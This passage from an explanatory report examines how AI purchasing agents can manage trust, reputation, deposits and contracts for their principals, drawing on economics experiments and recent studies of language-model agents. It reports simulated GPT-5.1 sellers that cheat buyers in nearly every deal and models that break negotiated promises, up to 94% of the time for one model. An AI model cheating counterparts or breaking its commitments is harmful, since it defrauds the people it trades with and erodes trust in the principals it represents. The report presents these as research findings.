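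After many repetitions, play roughly followed the theory, except that borrowers repaid more often and kept repaying until later in the sequence than it predicts. Camerer and Weigelt point out that this would be rational if lenders assigned their own "homemade" probability of 0.17 to a borrower preferring to repay, in addition to the probability the experimenters created.

That number doesn't seem to apply in other settings. Schmidt fitted several modified versions of the theory to data from this experiment and others. Some fitted well, but the size of the adjustment they needed wasn't consistent across designs. An agent can expect suppliers to protect their reputations until near the end, but it can't tell from these experiments how near.

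### What a public record achieves

Online markets give strangers a record of each seller's past conduct. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared such a market with two others, using 144 participants at Penn State University. A buyer and a seller each started a round with 35 cents. If the buyer ordered and the seller shipped, each ended with 50. If the seller kept the money without shipping, he ended with 70 and the buyer with nothing. The buyer risked 35 to gain 15, so ordering was profitable on average only if the seller shipped more than 70% of the time.

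Cheating in this game leaves the pair with the same 70 cents as no trade, so trade creates a surplus only if the seller ships. The participants played 30 rounds, half as buyers and half as sellers. In the first market, they met strangers they knew nothing about. In the second, they also met strangers, but the computer showed the buyer everything the seller had done before. In the third, the same two people met in every round.

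| Market | Share of rounds in which buyers ordered | Share who ordered from a seller with no record |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, no record | 37% | 65% |
| Strangers, with record | 56% | 77% |
| Fixed partners | 83% | 93% |

Buyers and sellers completed 2.8 times as many trades with the record as without it, and fixed partners completed 1.8 times as many as buyers and sellers with the record. In the market without records, 16 of the 48 participants ended up poorer than if nobody had traded, compared with none in the market with records.

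Sellers behaved well largely because it was profitable. Although everyone knew there would be 30 rounds, trade with records or fixed partners held up until the last two and then collapsed. Some sellers shipped in their final round, when they had nothing to gain, but too few did so to support a market. A companion paper, *Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004), concludes that sellers' own wish to be trustworthy does not sustain trade without a feedback system.

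In theory, the market with records should have worked as well as the one with fixed partners, because a seller has the same reason to ship whether the next buyer is the same person or a stranger who can see what he did. Bolton and colleagues trace part of the difference to who benefits from the information. A buyer who tries an unknown seller learns whether he ships. She uses this knowledge herself when they are fixed partners, but in the market with records it is other buyers who use it.

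The buyers' earnings in the market with records show what this costs:

| Seller's record | Buyer's average payoff from ordering | Shipping rate this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped his last order | 40 cents | 80% |
| No record | 31 cents | 62% |
| Did not ship his last order | 17 cents | 34% |

A buyer who didn't order kept 35 cents. In the market of strangers, ordering from a newcomer therefore cost her 4 cents on average, while ordering from a newcomer among fixed partners brought her 40 cents. An agent acting for a single buyer among strangers should have left newcomers to other buyers, but if every agent did so, no newcomer would ever get a record.

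Buyers also judged sellers partly by their own experiences with other sellers. When a seller had shipped his last order, 67% of buyers trusted him if their own last order had arrived, compared with 58% if their last seller had cheated them. One bad experience is some evidence about the market as a whole, but an agent with access to every seller's record should give it little weight.

Real feedback systems probably work less well than this one, in which the computer recorded every decision accurately. Bolton and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which buyers left feedback about half the time, and 89% of encounters over five months were between people who met only once. The partners in the experiment took turns as buyer and seller, so each could also answer cheating by cheating back, an advantage few companies have.

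### Language models in repeated markets

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, trading with one another in markets where buyers have to trust sellers who know more than they do. In car repair, for example, the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car, and the customer often can't check the work.

Each simulated market had four buyers and four sellers. A buyer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and got 10 if the seller solved it. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. Buyers saw each seller's two prices, then either chose a seller or stayed out and earned 1.6. In the basic version, a seller could give the cheap treatment for a big problem and still charge the higher price.

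Trade broke down when there was only a single round. Sellers with no stated objective, or whose prompt told them to maximise their own payoff, always planned to give the cheap treatment at the high price, which averaged 7 or 8. Buyers rightly stayed out, because the cheap treatment solves the problem only half the time and is therefore worth 5 on average.

Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets in which every agent could see its own past results. Prices fell and most buyers started to buy, but the sellers kept cheating. The table covers the sellers that had no concern for buyers. Its last column is calculated from the reported prices and cheating rates, assuming that half of all problems are small.

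| Sellers' objective | Could buyers recognise a seller? | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Average price paid | Buyer's expected earnings per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | No | 99.8% | 4.66 | 0.35 |
| None stated | Yes | 87% | 4.63 | 1.04 |
| Own payoff | No | 100% | 3.95 | 1.05 |
| Own payoff | Yes | 100% | 4.11 | 0.89 |

In every row, a buyer would have expected to earn more by staying out, but each purchase increased the joint gain. A cheap treatment costs 2 and is worth 5 on average, so the two sides share a gain of 3, compared with 1.6 if the buyer stays out. In the last row, the seller gets 2.11 of the 3 and the buyer gets 0.89. Repetition made these agents trade more, which raised the total but left the buyers' principals poorer than if their agents had refused to buy.

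Erlei and Meub report higher buyer incomes than this in the first three rows, between 1.61 and 2.87 per round. With prices and cheating rates like these, buyers could earn that much only if small problems made up roughly 63% to 73% of purchases. Luck in which problems the buyers drew may therefore explain part of the reported differences, including the finding that recognisable sellers raised buyers' incomes when sellers had no stated objective and lowered them when sellers pursued their own payoff. The cheating rates are more reliable, and they show that a private record made little difference to how sellers behaved.

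When the buyers could recognise sellers, they could have punished cheating by avoiding any seller who left their big problems unsolved. Instead, according to Erlei and Meub, they looked mainly at how low the prices were and paid little attention to what sellers gained by cheating. Evans and Krueger found a similar neglect of temptation in people. Human buyers also did poorly in an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules. They earned 1.21 per round when they could not recognise sellers and 0.94 when they could, but would have earned 1.6 by staying out.

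The sellers' instructions mattered far more than repetition. Sellers instructed to maximise the total payoff of both sides almost never cheated, and each buyer earned about 6.3 per round. But these sellers set their prices so low that they lost a total of about 60 per market over the 16 rounds. An agent that puts total surplus first can therefore also lose its principal money when it is the seller.

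All eight agents in each market were copies of one model, so these results may not hold for markets in which different models meet. But they do show that an agent that can threaten to stop trading will not necessarily use that threat. A company should check that its agent leaves a supplier that cheats.

A high rate of cooperation does not show whether an agent's trust serves its principal. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four small open models play 160 sessions of 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, both players chose at the same time whether to split a prize or steal it. Both split in about 74% of rounds, and one stole while the other split in fewer than 11%. But two of the four models split in every round of most sessions. Their opponent seldom stole, so the sessions give little evidence of whether these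 models would stop splitting with one that did. This matters because an agent that never stops gives a selfish counterpart no reason to split.

### When one agent serves many principals

In the repeated game above, the principal who gave something up to build the relationship also profited from it. But an AI product that buys for thousands of companies may deal with the same supplier repeatedly, even though each company deals with that supplier only once.

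An AI product that drops suppliers for cheating any client can protect a company that has no leverage of its own, such as one that needs a part only once and has no later order to withhold. Suppose the supplier knows about this policy, and there is a 95% probability that another client of the product will order from him next. His δ is then 0.95, and he would return up to 28.5 out of 30 to the one-time buyer to keep the other clients' business.

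The other clients may also want the principal to test new suppliers. Suppose that half of untested suppliers always return 15 and half always return nothing. Sending 10 to one of them costs a principal 2.5 on average. If he repays, each later order gains 5, and if he doesn't, the agent never orders from him again. The test is therefore worth an average of 2.5 for each later order that any client might place.

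A principal who will herself order again may be glad to pay for the test. It is worth 2.5 to her on each further order, and she can expect δ/(1 − δ) of them, so its total value to her is 2.5 × δ/(1 − δ). This exceeds the cost of 2.5 if δ is above 1/2, which means she expects more than one further order. With a δ of 0.8 she expects four, and the test costs her 2.5 for a benefit of 10.

The δ in this calculation has to be her own. The product as a whole may have a δ of 0.99, because some client will nearly always order next. At that δ the test is worth 247.5, and an agent that used this figure would test suppliers at the expense of clients who will never order again. The same problem appears on a small scale with the newcomers in the experiment by Bolton and colleagues. The first buyer to order from a newcomer lost 4 cents on average. If the newcomer shipped, which happened 62% of the time,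 the next buyer could expect to gain 5 cents by ordering from him, so the information was worth about 3 cents to her. Two later orders were enough to make the test worthwhile for the group, but the first buyer would have come out ahead only if she had placed both herself.

One way to make the test serve a principal who will not return to that supplier is to agree on it in advance. If 20 companies will each place one order with an untested supplier, in random sequence, the first bears the expected loss of 2.5 and the other 19 gain 2.5 each on average. Before they know the sequence, each can expect to gain 2.25, so joining such a pool is in a company's interest unless it already knows it will go first. Each member would also prefer the others to do the testing, so the pool works only if the agreement binds everyone.

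Compensation works even for a company that goes first. The product's operator could refund that company's 10 if the supplier keeps the money, and recover the cost from later clients. The refund costs 5 on average. Spread over the later orders, which happen only if the supplier proved honest, this is about 0.53 per order out of a gain of 5. The first company then expects to gain 2.5, and each later client still gains about 4.5.

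The operator can also make the test cheaper with a smaller first order. An order of 1 costs the tester only 0.25 on average, but later clients learn less from it if the supplier is patient enough to wait for a larger sum.

Preserving a supplier's goodwill can create a similar conflict between a company and other clients of the same AI agent product. Suppose a supplier owes the company parts worth 15 but delivers parts worth 11. If the agent presses for the missing 4, the supplier might give the product's next ten clients 14 each instead of 15. Dropping the claim would then save those clients 10 in total but cost the company 4. A loyal agent would therefore press the claim unless the company will place more than four of those ten orders itself or someone will make up its loss.

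The threat to drop a supplier who cheats can also hurt the client whose agent carries it out. A supplier who has cheated one client may be the only one who can deliver to the next in time, and he may be eager to repay that client in full to win back the business. If the agent refuses him to keep the threat credible, the client gives up a gain of 5 for the sake of other clients. A regular user of the product probably gains more from the threat over the years than she loses from an occasional refusal, but a one-time user may not.

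In each of these cases the principal needs to know whether the relationship she is paying for is hers or the product's. If the supplier behaves well because it wants future orders from the product's users, a company that switches to another product gives up that protection and the records that its own losses helped to create, which its competitors may go on using. A company that pays to test suppliers should therefore count only the later orders it expects to place while it still has access to the results, unless the operator lets it take the results with it.

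## How contracts and deposits secure the principal's share

An agent that deals with a supplier only once can keep the company's money and forgo the surplus, or send it and risk a loss. It can avoid this choice if the supplier makes a binding commitment before the agent sends the money.

Suppose the supplier leaves a deposit, B, with a neutral party, who will give it to the company if he returns less than an agreed amount, y. Keeping his promise costs him y and breaking it costs him B, so a supplier who cares only about money keeps it if B is at least y. In the running example, the agent sends 10 and the supplier promises to return 15. A purely selfish supplier would respond to different deposits as follows:

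| Deposit (B) | What the supplier does | Company's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps all 30 | −10 | 30 |
| 4 | Keeps all 30 and forfeits 4 | −6 | 26 |
| 10 | Keeps all 30 and forfeits 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 | Returns 15 | +5 | 15 |

The surplus is 20 in every row, but only the deposit of 15 leaves both sides strictly better off than no trade. With that deposit, the agent can send the whole stake without knowing whether the supplier is honest. An agent that maximised total surplus would send the stake even without a deposit, so it would have no reason to ask for one.

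Deposits have a cost. A supplier with 15 in cash hardly needs an advance of 10, so a deposit makes most sense when he can pledge something he can't use in production, or when a bank will guarantee his promise for a fee. The fee comes out of the surplus. A fee of 1 is small when the surplus is 20, but it uses up the whole gain from trade if an advance of 10 only lets the supplier deliver parts worth 11.

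The neutral party also has to be able to tell whether the supplier kept his promise. Suppose it catches nine defaults in ten but wrongly takes the deposit from one honest supplier in ten. Defaulting then costs the supplier 0.9B on average, and honesty costs him y + 0.1B. The deposit now has to be at least y/0.8, or 18.75 for a return of 15. If the neutral party's verdicts were no better than guesses, no deposit would be large enough.

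### Escrow, staged payment and contracts

In *escrow*, a third party holds the company's payment and releases it to the supplier once the parts arrive. This would suit the laptop purchase in *Binding Agent ID*, since a merchant with laptops in stock needs only assurance of payment. It works less well for a supplier who needs the money to buy materials. In the trust game, the stake grows only when the counterpart holds it, so a stake that stays in escrow produces no surplus. The supplier might borrow against the escrowed payment instead. If the loan costs 1, the surplus is 19.

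The escrow holder must be able to judge the goods, because a delivery receipt proves only that a box arrived. It must also guard against the buyer rejecting good parts to get her money back.

Staged payment limits how much the supplier can take at once. The agent could split the 10 into five payments of 2, each of which becomes 6, and wait for a return of 3 before sending the next. A supplier who disappears after the first payment costs the company 2 instead of 10. If he cheats only on the last payment, the company still gets back 12 for its 10.

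Staging alone doesn't make repayment rational, because nothing deters the supplier from keeping the last 6, and backward induction then undermines the earlier stages too. But with staging, a deposit of 3 secures the whole deal, instead of 15. It covers what he could gain by cheating at the last stage, and if he cheats earlier he also loses the remaining payments. Staging requires production that the supplier can divide, which rules out a job that starts with buying a machine for 10. It also requires an inspection at each stage, and five inspections at 1 each would use up the company's gain of 5.

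With a binding contract, the company can sue. Suppose it would win four times in five and recover the 15 it is owed, at a legal cost of 4. Suing brings in 8 on average, so the threat is credible. But the supplier still does better to default, since he saves 15 and expects to pay only 12. The company then loses 2 on average, even after suing. Damages must exceed 18.75 to deter him. If legal costs exceed what the company can expect to recover, it won't sue, and a supplier who knows this can ignore the contract.

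Wealth also affects whether a threat is credible. Calabuig, Fatas and colleagues, in *Carry a big stick, or no stick at all*, give the example of someone who is unhappy with her new house. If she can afford a good lawyer, her threat to sue the builder is credible, but if she has little money, the threat's credibility depends on how large his company is. They tested this with 96 students at the University of Valencia, who played trust games in which the truster could pay to destroy part of the counterpart's earnings. Each player started a round with either 10 or 40 units.

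The option to punish increased trust only when the truster was richer than the counterpart. The option generally made counterparts more trustworthy, but not when the truster's endowment was high. Wealthy trusters therefore sent more in the one case where the threat did not improve repayment. An agent for a large company could make the same mistake if it treated its principal's power to punish as evidence that suppliers will repay.

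### Trusting the enforcer

A company that uses an enforcer to avoid trusting the supplier may have to trust the enforcer instead. Suppose a selfish supplier breaks his promise to return 15, and the holder of his deposit either pays the company 15 or keeps the money. For the company to expect a gain, the holder must be honest with a probability above 2/3, the same threshold as for trusting a supplier who returns either 15 or nothing.

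Contracts and deposits help only because the agent usually knows more about the enforcer than about the counterpart. A bank or an established escrow service has handled many deals and has future business to lose. But if it fails, all its clients may be affected at once. A company that spreads its advances over twenty suppliers is well protected against one dishonest supplier, but not against the collapse of a single service holding all twenty deposits.

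Relying on an enforcer is still trust if the enforcer could keep or misdirect the money and nobody else would cover the loss. Insurance, or a court that can reach the enforcer's assets, shifts that risk to someone else. Software that automatically releases deposits removes the holder's discretion, but the company still relies on whoever wrote the program and whoever reports that the parts arrived.

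### Contracts that language models negotiate

Language models can already negotiate simple contracts that a program then enforces. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built the CT-Bench benchmark to test whether such contracts help. They argue that an agent should put its principal's interests first and cooperate only when both sides benefit.

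In CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 squares, which are mostly red or blue. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. In the main version, the players can't swap chips. They can only promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later moves, and they are free to break these promises.

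Half of the 80 boards are *asymmetric*, meaning that the red player can reach the goal alone but the blue player needs at least one red chip. Without a trade, the red player scores 70 by the shortest route and the blue player scores nothing. If she gives him one chip for nothing, she scores 65 and he scores 75. This creates a surplus of 70, but she loses 5. If he agrees to give her 10 points in return when he finishes, she ends with 75 and he ends with 65, so both score more than they would without a trade.

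Wyse and colleagues had six models play against copies of themselves: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Haiku-4.5, Meta's LLaMA Maverick and LLaMA Scout, and two sizes of Qwen-3 (235B and 30B). Without contracts, players broke an average of 32% of their promises to pay, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate was 1% for Haiku-4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On the asymmetric boards, no model produced a result in which both players did better than they could have alone.

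The models then negotiated contracts before the game began. In a *points contract*, each player could promise up to 20 of its points to the other on reaching the goal. In a *coded contract*, the players agreed which squares they would cover for each other, and a program transferred the chips automatically. A player without enough chips to honour the contract scored zero, which works like forfeiting a very large deposit. In a *natural-language contract*, another model read the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. The averages were:

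| Contract | Share of maximum joint score | Both players finished | Both beat going alone (asymmetric boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Coded | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Natural-language | 75% | 57% | 9% |

The coded contracts raised the joint score most, but on asymmetric boards the gains went mainly to the weaker player, whose average score was 68% higher than without a contract. The stronger player's average score did not change significantly. In 49% of these cases, the contract assigned both players the same number of squares, although only one of them needed help. Enforcement makes the other side keep its promise, but the principal benefits only if the agent has negotiated good terms.

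The joint score also didn't reliably show how well a model served its own side. LLaMA Maverick reached 97% of the maximum without any contract, the best of the six models, but the stronger player's help still went unrewarded. In a version of the game where players could swap chips directly, the two LLaMA models made the most trades that didn't benefit them, despite being prompted to be selfish.

Better information helped the stronger player bargain. When copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position, chips and best route, the stronger player secured a net 12.9 points in points contracts, compared with 5.1 when they could not. A company's agent should therefore find out how badly a supplier needs the order and be careful about revealing how badly the company needs the parts.

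A contract that covers only part of a deal can do harm if the agent treats it as complete. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, natural-language contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player on average. Both players finished in only 46% of these games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded one. When models declined further deals, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones.

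The judging model made only three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved under natural-language contracts, so misreading the agreements was not the main problem. But it could see every move on the board, whereas a real enforcer may have to judge whether a part will fail in six months. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. Wyse and colleagues also ran most of the six only once on each board with each type of contract.

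### When threats reduce repayment

A demand for security can also make a counterpart less willing to repay. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, showed this in an experiment with students in Bonn. They used the trust game with a tripled stake, gave both players 10 units, and had the truster state how much she wanted back. In one condition, 24 pairs played this game with no fine. In the other, 45 trusters could also threaten to fine the counterpart 4 units if he returned less than they had asked for. The fine did not go to the truster. The averages were:

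| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Amount returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Return share | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Truster's gain | +1.3 | −0.8 | +3.8 |

Trusters who threatened a fine lost money, and those who could have threatened one but chose not to made the largest profit. Those who waived the fine also sent more, but when Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the amounts sent and requested, the threat still reduced the amount returned by about 4.6 units.

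The threat of a fine did much more harm when trusters asked for a lot. When they wanted more than two thirds of the tripled stake, counterparts returned 22% under the threat and 60% when the truster had waived it. With more modest requests, the shares were 35% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The deposit calculation suggests another reason for the poor results. A fine of 4 can make a selfish counterpart return at most 4, so it could never secure a stake of 6.8. Trusters who threatened the fine lost some goodwill and gained very little security. In a second experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new trusters how counterparts had responded to the fine, and 34 of them still threatened it. An agent that copied them would be spending its principal's money on the satisfaction of punishing cheats.

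Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *When Punishment Fails*, extended the experiment to test whether counterparts resent the threat or respond to the incentive. In some games the truster chose whether to threaten a sanction, and in others chance decided. The main result was the same in both. When the sanction was large relative to the amount requested, most counterparts returned that amount. When it was small, the most common return was nothing, even if the counterpart knew that the truster had not chosen the threat. Houser and colleagues suggest that a sanction leads people to think about what is profitable instead of what is right.

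If so, an agent can avoid the problem by making the security large enough, but not by presenting its demand as company policy. The size of the sanction was fixed in this experiment, however, so it was large only relative to a small request. Even if a small request is met in full, the truster may get back less than she sent.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a restriction instead of a fine. One player decided how much to give up for the other's benefit, and the other could first impose a minimum. Many people gave less when the other player imposed a minimum than when she did not. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times. They largely confirmed that control reduces voluntary giving, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*,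 an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. An agent that asks for security should therefore allow for some loss of goodwill, without assuming that the loss will exceed the protection.

### When to ask for security

Let r be the return the agent expects without security, and c the total cost of security to the principal, including fees, inspections and any worse terms the supplier demands in exchange. Full security gives a risk-neutral principal y − s − c. Without security, she expects r − s, or gets zero if the agent declines the deal. Security is worth buying when c is less than both y − s and y − r.

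If suppliers return about 10 on average to a company that uses an AI agent, security that guarantees a return of 15 is worth up to 5 to the company. If a supplier with a long record would probably return 14 anyway, perhaps because he wants the next order, security is worth at most 1. In ordinary trade, the amounts are smaller. A supplier who promises parts worth 10.5 for an advance of 10, and delivers 98% of the time, returns 10.29 on average. If security costs more than 0.21, the agent should trust him without it. A risk-averse principal would pay somewhat more for security.

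The agent should be more careful with partial security, because it may lower r. At the return shares Fehr and Rockenbach found, a stake of 10 would bring back about 12.2 with no fine available and 9.1 under the threat of a fine, so unsecured trust is the better choice. Where unsecured trust isn't profitable, the agent can reduce the stake to fit the security. If a supplier can deposit only 6, the agent could send 4 and ask for 6 of the resulting 12, which gains the company 2 and the supplier 6. If the agent sent all 10 against the same deposit, a selfish supplier would forfeit the 6 and keep the rest, and the company would lose 4.

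## Whether every principal gains if all agents trust

Many companies both pay and receive money in advance. A company that loses 4 by trusting a supplier may gain 24 the next day, when a customer's agent trusts it on the same terms. If a company plays both roles equally often, an agent that maximises total surplus might serve its principal, as long as everyone else's agent does the same.

Suppose every principal is the truster in half of her encounters and the counterpart in the other half, and every agent sends 10 and returns 6. Her average gain per encounter is then

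½ × (−4) + ½ × 24 = 10.

The result would be the same with any other return. Her average gain is ½(y − s) + ½(ks − y), which simplifies to (k − 1)s/2 because y cancels out. Each principal therefore gets half the surplus, even if counterparts return nothing. If every agent declined to trust when the return was 6, each principal would gain nothing.

This argument gives even a selfish buyer a reason to want agents that value the supplier's money as much as their principal's, because she is the supplier in half of her encounters. Earlier, such agents looked more generous than most buyers would want.

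### What her own agent contributes

When her agent decides whether to send money, it controls only the half of the calculation in which she loses 4. Other principals' agents decide whether she gets the chance to gain 24. Her average gain per encounter, if counterparts return 6, is:

| | Other agents trust | Other agents withhold trust |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent trusts | 10 | −2 |
| Her agent withholds trust | 12 | 0 |

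A principal gains 2 more if her agent withholds trust, whatever the others do. But if every agent withholds it, each principal gets 0 instead of 10. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated than if no one did.

Her agent could also keep the 6 it is supposed to return. If it never sent or returned anything while everyone else did both, she would gain 15 per encounter.

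Withholding trust benefits a principal only because the return of 6 is less than the stake. If counterparts returned 15, a loyal agent would send the money anyway. If principals could agree on a return in advance, they would have no reason to choose 6. The average gain is 10 at any return, but with a return of 20 each principal would gain 10 in either role. Principals who are risk-averse, or who expect to be the truster more often than the counterpart, would prefer that. Counterparts would be more tempted to keep the money, so the agreement would need deposits or contracts to secure the return.

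### Unequal roles and stakes

The argument also assumes that the roles are symmetric. If a principal is the truster in a share ρ of her encounters, her average gain at a return of 6 is 24 − 28ρ. This is positive as long as ρ is below 6/7. The margin is narrower in ordinary trade, where an advance of 10 might let the supplier deliver parts worth 11 and he might deliver only 9:

| Share of encounters as truster | Average gain with a tripled stake and a return of 6 | Average gain when 10 becomes 11 and the return is 9 |
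|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −4 | −1 |

Households pay in advance for flights, concert tickets and building work but are rarely paid in advance themselves. If a household's agent made 50 payments of 10 each in a year and got back 6 each time, the household would lose 200 and the sellers would gain 1,200. The household would never recover its loss, because it never takes the sellers' role.

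A principal can lose even if she is in each role equally often, because the stakes may differ. At a return share of one fifth, she loses 0.4 for each unit she sends and gains 2.4 for each unit she receives. If she always sends 10 but receives only 1, she loses 4 as sender and gains 2.4 as receiver. She breaks even if she receives a sixth as much as she sends. In the example from ordinary trade, the stakes when she receives have to be half as large as when she sends. A small manufacturer that pays for its materials in advance but takes only a small deposit from customers might fall short of that.

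An agent can check both conditions in its principal's accounts, which show how often she pays in advance, how often others pay her, and how much. The accounts don't show whether other agents will keep trusting her.

### Whether other agents would keep trusting

If a share x of other agents trust, a principal whose agent also trusts gains 12x − 2 per encounter. When x is above 1/6, this is more than the principal would gain if no agents trusted. But a principal whose agent withholds trust gains 12x, and principals who compare results could notice the difference and change their agents' instructions.

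*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who make such comparisons. Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies for three group games, under instructions to be either "collective" or "selfish". In the *public goods* game, each player keeps or contributes one unit, and the group shares double the total contributions equally. In the *collective risk* game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the *common pool* game, players harvest a resource that runs out if they take too much.

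A population of 512 simulated users played these games through their agents. After each generation, every user compared her payoff with that of another user picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instructions if they had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the averages were:

| Game | Group size | Users with collective instructions | Welfare (0% = worst possible, 100% = best) |
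|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over and welfare collapsed. In the public goods game, this is partly because a contributor gets back 0.5 of each unit she contributes in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also suggest that some small groups happen to contain only collective agents and do so well that other users copy them.

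A trust game has only two players, so the results for 64 players may exaggerate how quickly trust would disappear. The simulated users also cared only about payoffs, while real ones may stay with a product out of loyalty or because switching is a nuisance. The agents were anonymous and could not communicate, so they could not build the kind of reputation that can make an agent worse off for withholding trust.

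Copying successful users does not always favour the selfish. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play another version of the collective risk game in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. Within a group, players who contribute less have higher expected earnings, unless the group falls short and the loss is certain.

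Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least did best, and the group succeeded less often. But in a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share of 20 did best when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high.

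Contributing can pay in this game because one missing share can make the whole group fail. Suppose the other five players contribute 20 each and the risk is 90%. A player who also contributes 20 keeps her other 20 for certain. If she contributes nothing, the group fails and she keeps her 40 only one time in ten, or 4 on average, so a loyal agent would contribute. But in the trust game with a return of 6, an agent that withholds trust destroys a surplus of 20 and saves its principal 4. The favourable result for fair sharers therefore doesn't apply to unprofitable trust.

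The same study suggests that many agents might cooperate by default. Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of catastrophe and contributing only cost them money. Most of them contributed less in that case when the prompt said only their own payoff mattered. A principal could therefore benefit for a while from other people's cooperative agents, but those people could change this behaviour with an instruction.

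People may also exploit agents that always trust. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Han, Leibo and colleagues review experiments in which people cooperated less with AI agents than with other people, and took advantage of agents they expected to be cooperative. The researchers warn that exploitation may become the norm if AI systems must cooperate with every user. A principal whose agent always trusts would then lose to people who do not intend to return her trust.

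### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a general model of agents that act for different principals. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. A problem of *control* arises when an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, either because it wants something else or is incompetent. A problem of *cooperation* arises when the agents work badly together, even if each one serves its own principal.

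The trust game can produce both a control problem and a cooperation problem. A principal who cares only about her own money has a control problem if her agent sends 10 to a supplier who will return 6. If all agents loyally withhold trust and every principal misses out on an average gain of 10, the principals have a cooperation problem.

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If the routes are worth the same to the passengers as to their cars, the motorway is better for each passenger whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beachfront instead, its passenger would get 2 rather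 than 3, but the other passenger would get 6 and the average would rise to 4.

If the passengers made the trip every day, their cars could take turns and each passenger would get 4 on average. This is the role-reversal argument again, and it has the same weakness. Taking the beachfront today helps a car's passenger only if the other car takes it tomorrow.

The paper also proves that loyal, competent agents can leave their principals with almost none of the welfare they could have had. It measures the shortfall as the gap between the best average welfare available and the welfare the agents achieve, divided by the gap between every principal getting her worst possible outcome and every principal getting her best. This fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1 even if each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always makes the best reply to the others, and the game has only one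 equilibrium.

The role-reversal game shows how this can happen. In its only equilibrium, every agent withholds trust and every principal gets 0, when each could have had 10. A principal's worst outcome is −2 and her best is 12, so the shortfall is 10/14 of that range, about 71%. If the stake grew 99-fold and counterparts returned nothing, universal trust would give each principal 490, while her worst outcome would be −5 and her best 495. Agents would still withhold trust, because sending 10 would still lose their principals 10, so the shortfall would be 98%.

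In equilibrium, each agent already does the best it can for its principal, given what the others do. If one agent alone started to trust, its principal's payoff would fall from 0 to −2, and the other principal's would rise from 0 to 12. The average would rise, but that does not mean the first principal should accept the loss.

The principals have to change what their agents can expect from one another. Sourbut and colleagues mention commitments, communication, norms and institutions as ways to do this. For example, a group of principals could bind their agents to trust one another and exclude any agent that doesn't. A loyal agent would join if its principal is in each role equally often, because membership is then worth 10 per encounter to her. The agent of a household that always pays first would not join unless the members also agreed to return more than 10.

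Better cooperation between agents does not by itself protect every principal. Sourbut and colleagues show that if the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable, both individually and together, the outcome is *Pareto-optimal* for the principals, meaning that no other outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. If the truster's agent sends 10 and gets 6 back, the outcome is Pareto-optimal because the truster could get more only if the supplier got less. But the truster is 4 poorer than if her agent had sent nothing.

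### How one person's delegate affects other people

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how one person's AI agent affects others. In its experiment, 243 people bargained in 81 groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players. Players took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline.

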